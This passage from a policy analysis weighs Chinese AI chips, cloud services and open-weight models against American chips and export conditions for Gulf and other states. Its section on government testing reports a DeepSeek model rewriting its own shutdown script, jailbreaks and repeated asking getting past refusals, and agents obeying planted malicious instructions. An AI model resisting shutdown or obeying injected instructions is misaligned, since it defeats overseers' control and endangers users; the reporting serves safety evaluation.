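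McGuire put this share higher, equating the same 35,000 chips with half of Huawei's 2025 output, based on his high estimate of 800,000 chips. But he also rated the best American chip as about five times as powerful as a 910C, so 35,000 of them equal about 175,000 910Cs, or 22% of that output. The share rises to 44% if each GB300 is a module with two processors, or if Huawei made only 400,000 chips. His conclusion that China could not easily match the order holds on any of these figures.

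The next table shows what Huawei could supply if it exported 1% or 5% of its 2026 production:

| | 1% exported | 5% exported |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents available | 8,800 | 44,000 |
| Orders like Egypt's, at half an H100 per chip | 9 | 44 |
| Orders like Egypt's, if buyers accept only 950DTs and Huawei exports the same share of those | 1 or 2 | 8 |
| Orders like the 35,000 GB300s | One tenth of one | Half of one |

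China can therefore supply several small projects without much effect on its own industry, but it cannot supply even one Gulf-sized project from 5% of its output. If the Egyptian chips are as fast as 910Cs, the second row falls to 5 and 27, but the conclusion is the same. Which chips buyers will accept matters more, because Huawei can offer some kind of AI chip to dozens of governments but its best inference chip to only a handful.

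Small orders can still be useful. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3, so 2,008 chips could form 31 groups. Slower chips might need larger groups, but the system would still be big enough for some government services. Exporting 5% might not be enough for a large campus until near the end of the decade. In Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030, that 5% would be 600,000 to 900,000 H100-equivalents, enough for seven to ten orders the size of the Gulf one.

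By then the chips should also be better. Huawei says it will double computing power with each generation, releasing the Ascend 960 in late 2027 and the 970 in late 2028. Epoch AI expects the 970 to approach the peak performance of Nvidia's B200, which came out in late 2024. Without the best lithography machines, SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, so most of the improvement has to come from larger dies and more of them in each package. Huawei also plans to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding, but the first Ascend to use it is not due until 2030. Nvidia plans to stack more advanced dies two years earlier. A chip four years behind Nvidia's may still be good enough for a government that only wants to run a modest model.

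### Why Beijing might export during a shortage

The Straits Times describes Huawei as the leader of a Beijing-backed campaign to export Chinese AI technology. Contributing a few thousand chips to such a campaign would take little from China's domestic supply. The Egyptian offer is about 1.3% as large as DeepSeek's planned order, so Beijing could fill it by slightly delaying a small part of DeepSeek's data centre.

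China would give up even less by exporting 950PRs, because they use none of the scarce HBM and so don't reduce the number of 950DTs that Huawei can make. Chinese companies do want 950PRs, as the price has risen by about a third this year. But they value them less than 950DTs, so Beijing might prefer to send 950PRs to foreign governments, as long as the buyers' models run acceptably on them.

Early exports would also prepare Huawei for the surplus that Bernstein predicts. If Huawei waited until it had chips to spare, it would have to find customers, train their engineers and fix unfamiliar software problems all at once. A few projects in 2026 and 2027 would give it experience and working examples to show other governments, and it would lose little even if the surplus came several years late.

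These reasons are much weaker for a large order. Matching the 35,000 GB300s would take about 175,000 950DTs, which is more than DeepSeek plans to install and over half of estimated 2026 production. Huawei would also have to turn away Chinese customers who are paying higher prices.

Washington has some control over how long the shortage lasts. Patel and colleagues report that during trade talks in 2025 China asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM and the tools for making it, but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. They thought Huawei had enough dies for five million 910Cs. With enough HBM for all of them, Huawei would produce about 4 million H100-equivalents a year, and five per cent of that would fill two Gulf-sized orders.

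## Whether Chinese cloud services abroad are independent of American chips

A government that wants Chinese computing power can rent it instead of waiting for Huawei to ship chips. A cloud company owns the machines, keeps them in its own data centre and charges by the hour or by the amount of work done. The customer needs an internet connection and a contract, but doesn't have to import hardware or build a data centre, and pays little up front.

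Renting can be much cheaper than buying. The 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 would cost $2.4 million at September's price for Ascend 950DTs, not counting servers and electricity. A ministry that used them ten hours a day on 250 working days would leave them idle for 71% of the year. A cloud company can sell the idle hours to customers in other time zones, so renting also lets China's scarce chips serve more users.

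Much of what cloud companies sell, such as storage, databases, website hosting and office software, runs on ordinary server processors, which the controls on AI chips do not cover. Customers who want AI can rent AI chips and install their own model, or send requests to a model that the provider runs and pay per token, a word fragment that the model processes or generates.

### What the Chinese clouds offer abroad

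The World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of the world's cloud computing exports, though it notes that Chinese providers have gained ground. Low-income countries probably have the greatest need to rent computing from abroad, since by the Bank's figures they have less than 0.1% of the world's capacity in data centres that let space to other companies.

Chinese providers sell cloud services from "regions", or groups of data centres in one area. Huawei Cloud opened regions in Johannesburg in 2019, Riyadh in 2023 and Cairo in 2024, and also has regions in Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia, Mexico, Brazil and Chile. Alibaba Cloud is strongest in Southeast Asia, with regions in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand. It serves the Gulf from Dubai and through a Saudi joint venture, and added a region in Mexico in 2025. Tencent Cloud has regions in Singapore,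 Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, and in 2025 it promised $150 million for its first data centre in Saudi Arabia.

A cloud region can host a tax agency's records without having any AI chips, so Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) looked specifically for AI hardware. *AI Compute Sovereignty* covers nine leading public cloud providers with about 70% of the world market. It separates three questions that people tend to blur when they discuss "sovereign" computing: how much AI computing power is in a country, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips.

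ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a count of 132 cloud regions with AI hardware in 33 countries. Nine of those countries had hardware suited only to inference. Brazil was the only country in South America with AI cloud regions, and South Africa the only one in Africa. American companies ran 87 of the regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*.

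China had 22 of the 132 regions, so Chinese companies must have run at least 17 elsewhere. The United States had 26, so American companies must have run at least 61 abroad. Chinese companies therefore had a much smaller presence abroad than American ones. The count gives a region with a few old chips the same weight as one with thousands, and it leaves out private and government clouds. A Chinese-run region may also use mostly Nvidia chips, in which case its customers still depend on the US government for any expansion.

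### Which chips the Chinese clouds run abroad

Chinese cloud services abroad probably depended heavily on Nvidia for AI work until late 2026. In June, Mark Chen, who runs Huawei Cloud in Latin America, said the company was still studying whether to use its newest Ascend chips in its services there. He gave no timetable and described the 950 family as "still in the early stages" of deployment even in China (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). If Huawei had not yet installed its latest chips in its own foreign cloud, its competitors are unlikely to have done so.

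Alibaba also designs AI chips. In August it began renting out a large system built from them, but only to customers in China, according to TechRadar's *Rent a supernode by the hour*. Meanwhile, Chinese developers were renting Nvidia chips in other countries, mostly in Southeast Asia. Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips after US curbs* (2026) calls this a "crucial workaround". This evidence doesn't show which chips are in any particular data centre in Jakarta or Riyadh, and some data centres there may hold older Ascend chips.

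A Chinese company could get Nvidia chips abroad by having a foreign subsidiary buy them or by renting them from someone else. Two American measures in 2026 dealt with these routes in turn.

The May 31 guidance covered purchases of chips. It restated that selling advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries requires a licence, a requirement that Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* dates to November 2023. Exporters had begun to doubt whether the requirement still applied, because the AI diffusion rule, which the government never enforced, had moved it to a different part of the regulations (Holland & Knight, 2026).

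Chinese cloud companies' foreign subsidiaries have been unable to buy Nvidia chips freely for three years. The Nvidia chips they bought earlier are now nearing the end of their working life, which Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy put at three to five years for an AI chip.

Renting computing power to Chinese companies needed no licence until the rule of November 19. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, supplied them with computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centres, including some in Malaysia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). American officials also suspect it of diverting chips to China itself, which was already illegal before the rule.

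The rule seems to affect Chinese clouds' local customers as well as Chinese developers. Morrison Foerster describes it as covering data centres that provide significant computing power "to or for" companies with a Chinese parent. Suppose Alibaba Cloud rents Nvidia servers from a Thai data centre and resells time on them to a Thai bank. The bank has no Chinese owner, but the data centre's customer is Alibaba, so the operator would probably need a licence once the total computing power passed about 760 H100s.

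That threshold still allows a modest inference business. Together, 760 H100s have enough memory to hold 21 copies of Kimi K3, but they would take more than ten years to complete the 10<sup>26</sup>-operation training run described earlier. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have until about February 17, 2027 to get a licence, so some Chinese offers based on Nvidia chips may continue until then and shrink afterwards.

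American clouds have an advantage because their exemption in Malaysia and Thailand requires only monthly reports (Stan 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Customers in the region will therefore probably rent from Microsoft or Amazon, at least until Chinese companies can offer enough Ascend chips.

### Huawei rents out the Ascend 950

Huawei Cloud began offering Ascend 950 clusters to overseas customers on November 30, two months after launching them in China. Peter Zhou, Huawei Cloud's chief executive, had presented the AI Cluster Service in September at Huawei's annual conference in Shanghai, along with a service that provides models to AI agents (Gibson, 2026, *Huawei is building an open agentic cloud*). Foreign customers can now rent Huawei's current chips as a standard commercial product for the first time.

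TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports Huawei's claim that the service can sustain a training job for 40 days and recover from a failure within ten minutes. An outside customer needs to confirm this. The training run used as an example above would take about 90 days on 63,000 of these chips, more than twice as long as the 40 days Huawei claims.

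TechNode doesn't identify any data centres or customers, or say how many chips are involved. IT Reseller's *Huawei soll seine KI-Cluster nun weltweit vermieten* (2026) ("Huawei to rent out its AI clusters worldwide") reports strong demand in Southeast Asia and the UAE, but also doesn't name anyone who has signed up. Huawei's chairman, Xu Zhijun, says customers are interested because they want more than one supplier. That fits the view that partners are hedging, but Xu is selling the service, and customers can inquire without committing to buy.

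The best clue to the hardware is a new data centre in Shantou, a port in southern China. It opened in mid-November to serve foreign customers, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) ("Huawei presents the first 'export' AI cluster based on Ascend 950DT accelerators"), which cites the South China Morning Post. Huawei and several other Chinese companies set it up for 1 billion yuan, or about $150 million. Guangdong Tianyima operates it at the site where China Telecom's undersea cables come ashore. ServerNews does not say whether Huawei Cloud's overseas service uses it.

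At 250,000 yuan for each 950DT, the entire budget would buy 4,000 chips, equivalent to about 2,000 H100s. The real number is probably lower, since the budget must also cover servers, networking and cooling. Even so, a few thousand chips could run dozens of copies of a large model.

### Exporting tokens instead of chips

Chinese officials call this business "token export". A user abroad sends a request by cable, a model in China answers it, and only the answer leaves the country. Users in parts of Southeast Asia were getting answers from Shantou in April, before the new cluster opened, according to the state-run Invest in China's *Tokens are China's next goldmine*. Shanghai's Lingang zone has similar plans. Yicai Global's *Shanghai FTZ's Lingang Special Area to Become Global Hub* lists early requests for AI teaching services in Southeast Asia and for processing cultural data about Angkor in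 Cambodia. Payment takes place in China, so the tax revenue stays there.

Distance is a minor problem for most uses. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip over a 3,000-kilometre cable from Shantou to Singapore takes around 30 milliseconds. On a 950DT, the 70-gigabyte model from the earlier example takes more than five seconds to write a 300-token answer. Even a cable several times as long would add only a fraction of a second.

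For Beijing, token export avoids much of the difficulty of selling chips during a shortage, because the chips stay in China and the operator can reassign them to Chinese companies if foreign demand is weaker than expected. Foreign customers therefore risk having their service slow down or stop when a Chinese developer needs the capacity.

Data security is a bigger obstacle. A Malaysian ministry worried that American courts could demand its files would instead be sending them to China, where the law requires companies to assist state intelligence work. The ministry could remove names and other sensitive details first, or use the service only for public documents, but these limits rule out many of the tasks governments want AI for. American law may also remain a problem, because the Commerce Department's warning about Ascend chips refers to using them, which a customer can do without owning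 them.

A Chinese cloud company that wants to sell AI services in Malaysia therefore has four ways to do it, each with a different weakness:

| Source of computing power | American restriction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips that it buys for Malaysia | Licence required since November 2023 | Little prospect of new supply |
| Nvidia chips that it rents in Malaysia | Licence required above about 760 H100s since November 2026 | Too small for large training runs |
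| Ascend chips that it installs in Malaysia | Warning of possible penalties | Huawei has few to spare |
| Ascend chips in China | Warning of possible penalties | Data leaves Malaysia |

Only the two Ascend options avoid depending on Nvidia, and Huawei still uses imported memory in those. The November rule weakens what Chinese clouds can offer now, but it will probably push them towards Ascend and so make their later services more independent. According to ServerNews, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, similarly predicted that the ban on remote access would hurt China's AI industry in the short term but speed up the development of Chinese alternatives.

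### Which customers could switch today

A government could move its email, document storage or public website to a Chinese cloud now, and a threat to withhold Nvidia chips would do little to stop it, because none of these services needs an AI chip. Chinese providers already have data centres in many of the countries concerned. The move would still take months of work on software and records, and it might damage relations with Washington.

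Small-scale inference is also possible today if the data can go to China. A school system could pay for a Chinese model by the token and easily change provider later. A hospital that must keep patient records in the country has a harder choice between using a Chinese provider's local cloud region, where the AI chips may be old or few, and running its own machines.

| Customer's need | Could a Chinese cloud meet it in December 2026? |
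|---|---|
| Office software, websites and ordinary government hosting | Yes, from a local region in many countries |
| AI assistant that handles no sensitive data | Yes, from China |
| AI services whose data must stay in the country | In some places, on a small scale |
| Retraining a small model | Probably, if the customer can work with Huawei's software |
| Training a frontier model | No |

Customers who can switch to a Chinese cloud can usually switch to an American one too. A ministry that dislikes the conditions on a chip purchase could rent from Microsoft without holding a licence itself. Washington might therefore do better to put safety obligations on the cloud company, which can see how much computing power each customer uses. The November rule already requires data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users, though for security reasons.

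Such an obligation does not apply to a ministry that rents computing power in Shantou. The ministry's own government also loses some control. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, discusses the idea that states can govern AI through the computing hardware on their territory. A country that imports tokens has no hardware to inspect. The loss to safety is small for a ministry's chatbot, because the main dangers come from much larger systems.

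Developers of those systems cannot yet move to a Chinese cloud abroad. Even if Shantou had 4,000 chips and gave all of them to one customer, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take nearly four years. To finish within a few months, a state would need about 16 such data centres, linked closely enough to work as one machine.

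## What Chinese open-weight models replace and what they do not

A government that wants Chinese AI without sending its data to Shantou can download a model and run it in its own country. In early November, Moonshot AI put the weights of its strongest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Once a ministry has a copy, nobody can recall it. The download needs no US licence and isn't subject to the conditions that American companies and officials set for users of Claude or GPT.

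China's chip shortage doesn't hold back exports of open-weight models, because copying a file costs almost nothing and the user supplies the chips. The shortage may even encourage these exports. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Chinese developers struggle to serve their users while also training new models. If they publish the weights, other companies can serve some of those users.

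Outside China, most of the chips that could run these models are American. A free Chinese model therefore weakens conditions on access to American models much more than conditions on chips. It may even let Washington attach stricter conditions to chips. In the earlier example, a large campus was worth 100 with American chips and 4 with Chinese ones. If a good free model makes any computing power a fifth more valuable, those values rise to 120 and 4.8. The heaviest burden the buyer would tolerate, which is the difference between the two, rises from 96 to about 115. For the small cluster, worth 10 with American chips and 8 with Chinese ones, it rises only from 2 to 2.4.

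### How close the models are to the American frontier

When Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on October 23, it looked almost as good as the best American models. The testing company Artificial Analysis scored it 55 on its general index, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. At the end of October, Artificial Analysis replaced its tests with harder, more realistic ones and kept many of the questions secret. VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn ước tính* (2026) ("China's open AI models may be weaker than estimated") reports the new scores. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (Qi Ruifeng, 2026) ("Why are American models ahead again?") has the most recent ones, and K3.1 Pro now ranks twelfth.

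| Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Best American model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tests, October | 55 | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 3 |
| New tests, early November | 46 | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 12 |
| New tests, early December | 47 | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 18 |

Sridhar Ramaswamy, who runs the cloud company Snowflake, asked whether open models had really been catching up or whether the old tests had leaked. Developers can train a model to do well on questions they have seen. But the new tests also include more tasks that are long and difficult, and Chinese models may be worse at those. The overall scores are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

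Estimates of the lag in months vary for similar reasons. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind closed ones since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private-test figure may be too high, according to the paper, because testers often use outside companies to run the Chinese models, and some of those companies run them badly.

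Even a ten-month lag may not matter much to a ministry that wants to translate letters or summarise reports. 虎嗅网's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026) ("Judging the gap between Chinese and American models in 2026") found in June that Chinese models were close to American ones on short tasks and reading documents, but much less reliable on jobs that take hours, such as changing many files in a large program. A government that wants AI agents to do that kind of work would lose more by choosing a Chinese model.

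Price is a weaker reason to switch to K3.1 Pro than it was with earlier Chinese models. Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens, which is half the price of Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Unlike Moonshot, OpenAI doesn't give customers a copy of the model to keep.

### What government testers found

The most careful public test of a leading Chinese open model measured its hacking ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the original Kimi K3 in July 2026, just before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the results.

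One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside Google's Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for the stages it completes. In the other test, the model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines, in 32 steps that would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model got ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens.

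| | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that led to full control of the target program | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | – | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 for the best two |

The American score on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 was clearly weaker than the American models, but its one complete attack shows that it can sometimes break into a small, badly defended network by itself. The simulation was easier than a real attack in some ways, since nobody was actively defending the network and setting off an alarm carried no penalty.

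The testers switched off the safeguards on the closed American models to measure their full capabilities, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. For someone who wants help with a crime, the practical gap between K3 and an American model is therefore smaller than the gap in their scores, and K3 may be more useful.

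UK AISI found much the same with two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and that the testers got past this by asking again. AISI estimated that the two models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking, while the open models it tested in 2025 were six to ten months behind. A full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

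CAISI had already tested older DeepSeek models in September 2025. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents running on it were also 12 times as likely as those running on American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. The first result concerns safety, while the second mostly concerns the user's security. These results call for some caution because CAISI's parent department promotes American AI exports, but Britain's findings point the same way.

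The safety organisation Concordia AI found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to rewrite the script for shutting it down in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Someone who downloads the weights doesn't get those filters.

### Who uses them

Hugging Face's 2026 report, which 虎嗅网 cites, found that Chinese models made up about 41% of open-model downloads worldwide over the past year. Many of these were small models that run on a home computer. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, since one company may download a model hundreds of times while another downloads it once and uses it to serve millions of people.

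Traffic figures suggest that paid use of these models is small relative to the attention they get. According to VnExpress, Dax Raad of the software company OpenCode estimated that a single Nvidia rack, costing $6 million to $7 million, could have handled nearly all the DeepSeek traffic on OpenRouter on October 27. OpenRouter gives programmers access to models from many providers, but it is only part of the market, and its figures would not include a ministry running a model on its own machines.

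American companies use Chinese models too. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) describes a congressional report of November 20 that names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. According to the report, companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise, and removing them later would take years. The Republican chairs of two House committees wrote the report. They object to the models on security rather than safety grounds and want to bar them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, so they had a reason to stress how far the models had spread.

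Two partner governments have backed projects that start from Alibaba's Qwen models. In September 2025, Abu Dhabi's state-funded AI university and G42 released K2 Think, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model made by training Qwen further. They ran it on chips from the American company Cerebras. In November, AI Singapore, a national programme, used Qwen for a new version of SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages. Earlier versions started from models by Google and Meta.

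K2 Think shows how a state can use a Chinese model and American chips together. Washington authorised G42's first Nvidia purchases two months after the model's release, and nothing public suggests that the company's use of Qwen was an obstacle. Washington might have treated the use of Huawei chips very differently, given its warnings about Ascend.

### How many chips it takes to serve a ministry or a country

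Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for any one token. Its developers divided most of the model into 896 "experts", or smaller networks, and the model picks 16 for each token. This greatly reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, because the next token may use any of the experts.

Kimi K3's published file stores most parameters in four bits and is 1.56 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 20 H100s. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) describes running one copy on 32 H100s, partly because the model has to divide evenly among the chips. Hyperstack, which rents out chips, charged $64 an hour for them. Newer chips have more memory, so fewer are needed. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide from the makers of popular free software for running models, gives a minimum of eight Nvidia GB300s.

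The number of chips needed for a real service depends on how much people use it. The following estimate rests on these assumptions:

- Each request has 3,000 tokens for the model to read, and the model writes 1,000, including its reasoning.
- Each token takes two operations per active parameter, or 208 billion operations.
- An H100 achieves 20% of its peak of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second when reading and 5% when writing, because writing is limited by memory speed.
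- At the busiest time, requests arrive at twice the average rate.

Reading then occupies one chip for 3.1 seconds and writing for 4.2 seconds, so each request uses about 7.3 seconds of an H100's time.

| | Ministry | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000 staff | 10 million people a day |
| Requests per user per day | 20, over eight hours | 10, over 24 hours |
| Requests a second at the busiest time | 14 | 2,300 |
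| H100s needed, in groups of 32 | 128 | 17,000 |
| Yearly rent at Hyperstack's price | $2.2 million | $300 million |

These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Skilled engineers would get more out of each chip, but the estimate leaves out the extra computation that long documents require. Hyperstack's price is for "spot" machines, which are normally cheaper because the provider can take them back. The type of use matters more. The ministry would need about 1,000 H100s if its staff started using agents that read and write ten times as many tokens. A model the size of K2 Think could handle the original workload on around 30.

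The ministry could manage without American chips. If an Ascend 950DT does half the work of an H100, the ministry would need 256 of them, and the 2,008 chips that Huawei offered Egypt would serve seven such ministries. Serving the whole country would take 34,000 chips, more than a tenth of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. A state that wants to offer a large model to its whole population will therefore probably still need Washington's permission, even if it uses a free Chinese model.

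### Conditions on models and conditions on chips

Many proposed safety obligations assume that a developer can control its model after release by watching for misuse, banning users, improving its filters or withdrawing the model. UK AISI notes that a developer permanently gives up these options when it publishes the weights. Downloaded copies keep their training to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often undo it easily.

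Washington also has little power to make a Chinese developer test its models. Even the White House's own voluntary reviews of frontier models reportedly left out open models as of August, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But if a Chinese model runs on Nvidia chips in a country such as Malaysia, the data centre's chip licence could still set terms for what the operator does.

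| Safety obligation | Closed American model | Chinese open model on American chips |
|---|---|---|
| Test a model before release | Washington can require it of the developer | Washington could allow the data centre to run only tested models |
| Watch for misuse | The developer can do it | Only the operator can, if it keeps records |
| Block dangerous requests | The developer runs filters | The operator can add filters |
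| Withdraw a dangerous model | The developer can switch it off | The operator can delete its copy, but others remain |
| Report incidents | The developer and the operator can do it | The operator can do it |
| Disclose large training runs | The data centre can do it | The data centre can do it |

Disclosure of large training runs is the easiest of these to keep, because it concerns how customers use the chips, whichever model they start from. A rule that allows only tested models would be harder to enforce. An inspector could compare a digital fingerprint of the operator's file with that of the tested version, but changing even one parameter changes the fingerprint, and adapting the model to a local language changes many. The operator would need a new test for each version, or the inspector would have to accept small changes that might have removed the safeguards.

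Monitoring use is even harder to agree on. A ministry that downloaded a model to keep its documents private will not want to send American officials records of its requests. It might agree to keep the records itself and report serious incidents.

All these conditions depend on the operator needing a lot of American chips. A criminal group could run Kimi K3 on 32 H100s, which cost about $1,500 a day to rent at Hyperstack's price. That is far below the threshold of a rule like November's, which starts at about 760 H100s. Conditions on chips can therefore cover national AI services and large training runs, but they would probably miss the people most likely to use an open model for an attack. A stricter deal with the UAE would not change that, because the same weights are available to everyone else.

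Washington could instead bar partners from running Chinese models on American chips, as it already bars those models from its export packages. That would amount to demanding that partners side against China. It would improve safety only if they switched to models with better safeguards, and American open-weight models have many of the same problems as Chinese ones.

### Whether Beijing will keep allowing open releases

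China has begun to regulate the export of models but has not stopped open releases. In July officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). In a speech later that month, President Xi Jinping called for more open-source AI but also for security and control. Webster concludes that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two aims. Like Woodward and Rogoyski, he thinks cyberattacks on China could lead Beijing to stop open releases.

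On October 16 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Some are outright bans, such as one on the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft excludes technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Public consultation closed on November 15. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), reads the proposal as a sign that Beijing can cut off the supply of open models, though it isn't doing so now.

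The draft also exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, where the model stays on the provider's servers. If Beijing applied the controls strictly, foreigners could still use the best Chinese models but could no longer download them.

Chinese developers have started to withhold some capabilities from their own models. Moonshot says it removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before it published the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). But K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of the original Kimi K3, which is still available.

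DeepSeek went further on December 3 with a policy on when it will publish weights. ChinaTechNews explains that the company will compare each new model with existing ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The strictness of the review depends on the result:

- **Weaker than the best open model in an area:** DeepSeek can publish the weights under its normal procedures.
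- **At least as strong as the best open model, but weaker than leading closed ones:** it must first test the model without filters, reduce the risks and get approval from its ethics committee.
- **At least as strong as leading closed models:** it must also show that the model stays a safe distance below certain danger thresholds.

These are safety obligations of roughly the kind that O'Keefe and Belfield want governments to impose, and DeepSeek adopted them without any American chip deal. They are weaker than a binding rule, because DeepSeek relies on its own experts' judgement and doesn't promise to publish its full analysis. The first category could also loosen over time, because whenever a competitor publishes a more dangerous model, DeepSeek can release a slightly less dangerous one with no extra review.

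## How the UAE and Saudi Arabia have responded to American conditions

Chinese companies can offer a Gulf state free models and perhaps a small computing cluster, but not a large data center campus. Since 2021, the UAE and Saudi Arabia have had several chances to choose between American technology with conditions and an alternative. The UAE once walked away from a fighter jet deal, but its main AI company has since agreed to most of what the US government is known to have asked. Saudi Arabia has a shorter record of such choices and has kept more options open.

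### The F-35 talks

In January 2021 the United States agreed to sell the UAE 50 F-35 stealth fighters, plus armed drones and other weapons, for about $23 billion. The UAE would have been the first Arab country in the Middle East to fly the F-35, according to the Washington Institute's *Unpacking UAE F-35 Negotiations*. The Biden administration reviewed the sale and decided in April to go ahead, but it wanted limits on the UAE's use of the aircraft and its ties to China.

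The UAE suspended the talks that December. Karam (2021), in *UAE suspends discussions with US on F-35 sale over sovereignty concerns*, quotes an Emirati official who blamed "technical requirements, sovereign operational restrictions and cost-benefit analysis". The operational restrictions were probably American rules on where and how the UAE could fly its own planes, which a government might find intolerable in a war.

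The other problem was the UAE's use of Huawei equipment in 5G mobile networks. The Biden administration wanted security requirements that would protect the F-35 from Chinese spying, according to C4ISRNET's *F-35 fighters, 5G networks, and how the UAE is trying to balance*. Defense Mirror's *US 'Taken Aback' by UAE's Decision to Suspend F-35 Sale Talks* (2021) relays a Chinese media report that Washington wanted the UAE to remove the Huawei equipment within four years, which is weak evidence for the deadline. The Soufan Center (2021), a research group, also reported that the UAE was balking at limits on its relations with China. A month after the talks stopped, Abu Dhabi was still working with Huawei.

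It is hard to tell which demand mattered more. The official named the operating restrictions but had good reason not to discuss China in public. *Three Broken Teacups*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, lists both demands among the causes.

The UAE's substitute for the F-35 was the French Rafale. It had just signed a deal for the fighters, according to the Middle East Institute's *Strategic Maneuvering*, and The Soufan Center saw the purchase as an attempt to make Washington drop its remaining conditions. The suspension may also have been a bargaining move. The same official called the United States the UAE's "preferred provider" and said the talks might reopen, according to The War Zone's *UAE F-35 Stealth Fighter Deal Hangs By A Thread*.

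The F-35 episode shows that the UAE is willing to refuse American terms, but it is a poor guide to how the UAE would respond to conditions on AI chips. A country that gives up the F-35 can still buy a good European fighter, whereas no European company sells an equivalent of Nvidia's chips and China has few chips to spare.

### G42 gives up Chinese equipment

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs G42, a state-backed AI company in Abu Dhabi. From 2023, exports of advanced chips to the UAE needed American licences, and G42's use of Huawei equipment gave officials a reason to refuse them.

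G42 removed its Huawei equipment and moved work onto Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026). In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. Microsoft said that a binding agreement with the American and Emirati governments backed the deal, and that the deal let Microsoft audit how G42 used its technology.

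This concession was much smaller than the one the UAE had resisted in 2021, because it covered one company's operations rather than national phone networks. G42 could also replace what it removed with American products, and Microsoft's money made the concession easier to accept. In both cases Washington asked the Emiratis to align against China in order to protect American technology.

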